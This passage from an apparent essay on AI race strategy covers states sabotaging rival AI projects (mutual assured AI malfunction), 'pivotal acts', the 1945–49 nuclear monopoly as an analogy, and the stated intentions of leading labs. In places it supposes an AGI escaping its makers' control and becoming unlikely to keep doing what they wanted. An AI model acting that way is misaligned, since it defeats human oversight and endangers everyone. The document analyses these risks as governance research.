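A government that fears a rival's AI project can respond in ways a company can't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate the world with AI, because the bid would threaten them if it succeeded and also if the rival lost control of its AI. They could secretly degrade the rival's training runs, hack its systems or bomb its data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

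Officials in Beijing could see a pivotal act planned in California as this kind of bid. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the plan might provoke an attack before the AI was ready, and a project that expected an attack would have reason to rush and work in secret. Their argument also weakens Yudkowsky's case, because if governments can stop each other's AI projects by sabotage, people don't need an aligned AGI to stop them.

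It isn't clear that rival states can deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while leaders can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A state might therefore doubt the threat enough to go ahead with a project, and its rival might still start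 a war over it.

Katzke and Futerman describe a related problem with secrecy. Rivals can keep up with a project if their spies can steal its research, but they have more reason to attack if the spies can't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. According to the game's designers, a state in that position would probably feel justified in going to war, because no treaty protected its independence once someone else had the AI. Real governments might not act as the players did, but the designers' explanation suggests that the leader could offer its rivals such a treaty in advance.

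### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical case is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some people wanted the country to preserve its monopoly by using them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government never carried out such a strike.

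In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations instead. An international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of atomic energy, carried out inspections, and imposed penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

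Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. The United States had not announced a plan to destroy Soviet reactors, but its bomb was frightening enough by itself. That fits Miller's version of the worry better than Critch's, and suggests that renouncing pivotal acts would calm rivals only a little if a company was about to become able to carry one out. The Baruch Plan also gives reason to doubt that rivals would trust a promise to hand power back later. The United States publicly made a promise of that sort, with an inspection system attached, and the Soviet government didn't accept it.

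The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly fails in several ways. Preventive war would have killed huge numbers of people, and American planners didn't know where all the Soviet facilities were. Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act would destroy chips without killing people, so it might tempt a leader far more. A Soviet bomb also couldn't act on its own, so the world's survival after the American monopoly ended doesn't show that it would survive a second or fifth AGI if any one of them could escape its makers and kill everyone.

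Alexander also points out that nuclear weapons were unusual because a country either had them or didn't. There was no slightly worse version that destroyed only half a city. He compares most AI progress to the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a somewhat worse product. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it suddenly improved itself beyond everyone's reach, and he thinks such an AI would be very unlikely to keep doing what its makers wanted.

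### What the leading labs wanted

Critch's impression, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, was that the leading labs had no plans for a pivotal act. The best-known public documents don't contradict this, but they show that some founders and executives feared what would happen if somebody else won the race.

In a 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and Sutskever worried about a company structure that would let Musk do so. Nobody in the emails proposed a pivotal act, and DeepMind had announced no plan to shut anyone down, but fear of a particular winner still helped bring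 a new competitor into the race. This is probably the best real example of the mechanism Critch described.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to advocating dominance in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition would also block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, which goes further than trying to stay ahead because it deliberately slows rivals down. But governments impose export controls openly and can lift them, and the controls leave existing hardware in place. Katzke and Futerman argue that passages like these still give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

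Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and that Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. That September, Amodei called for slower development at the frontier, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support. Two months later, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. Even if the accusation is true, taking part in a race is different from planning to disable the other participants.

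The difference matters because a company that merely finishes second keeps its staff and computers and can try again. In the two-developer game, its value for losing might be close to 0.8. A company that expects the winner to destroy its hardware has much more to fear. But both plans begin with the same chips and researchers, and a large enough lead could give a company the power to disable its rivals even if it had never meant to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate others. For the same reason, a company's good intentions would do little to reassure its rivals. Inspections, or shared control that prevented the company from changing its mind, would give them something they could check.
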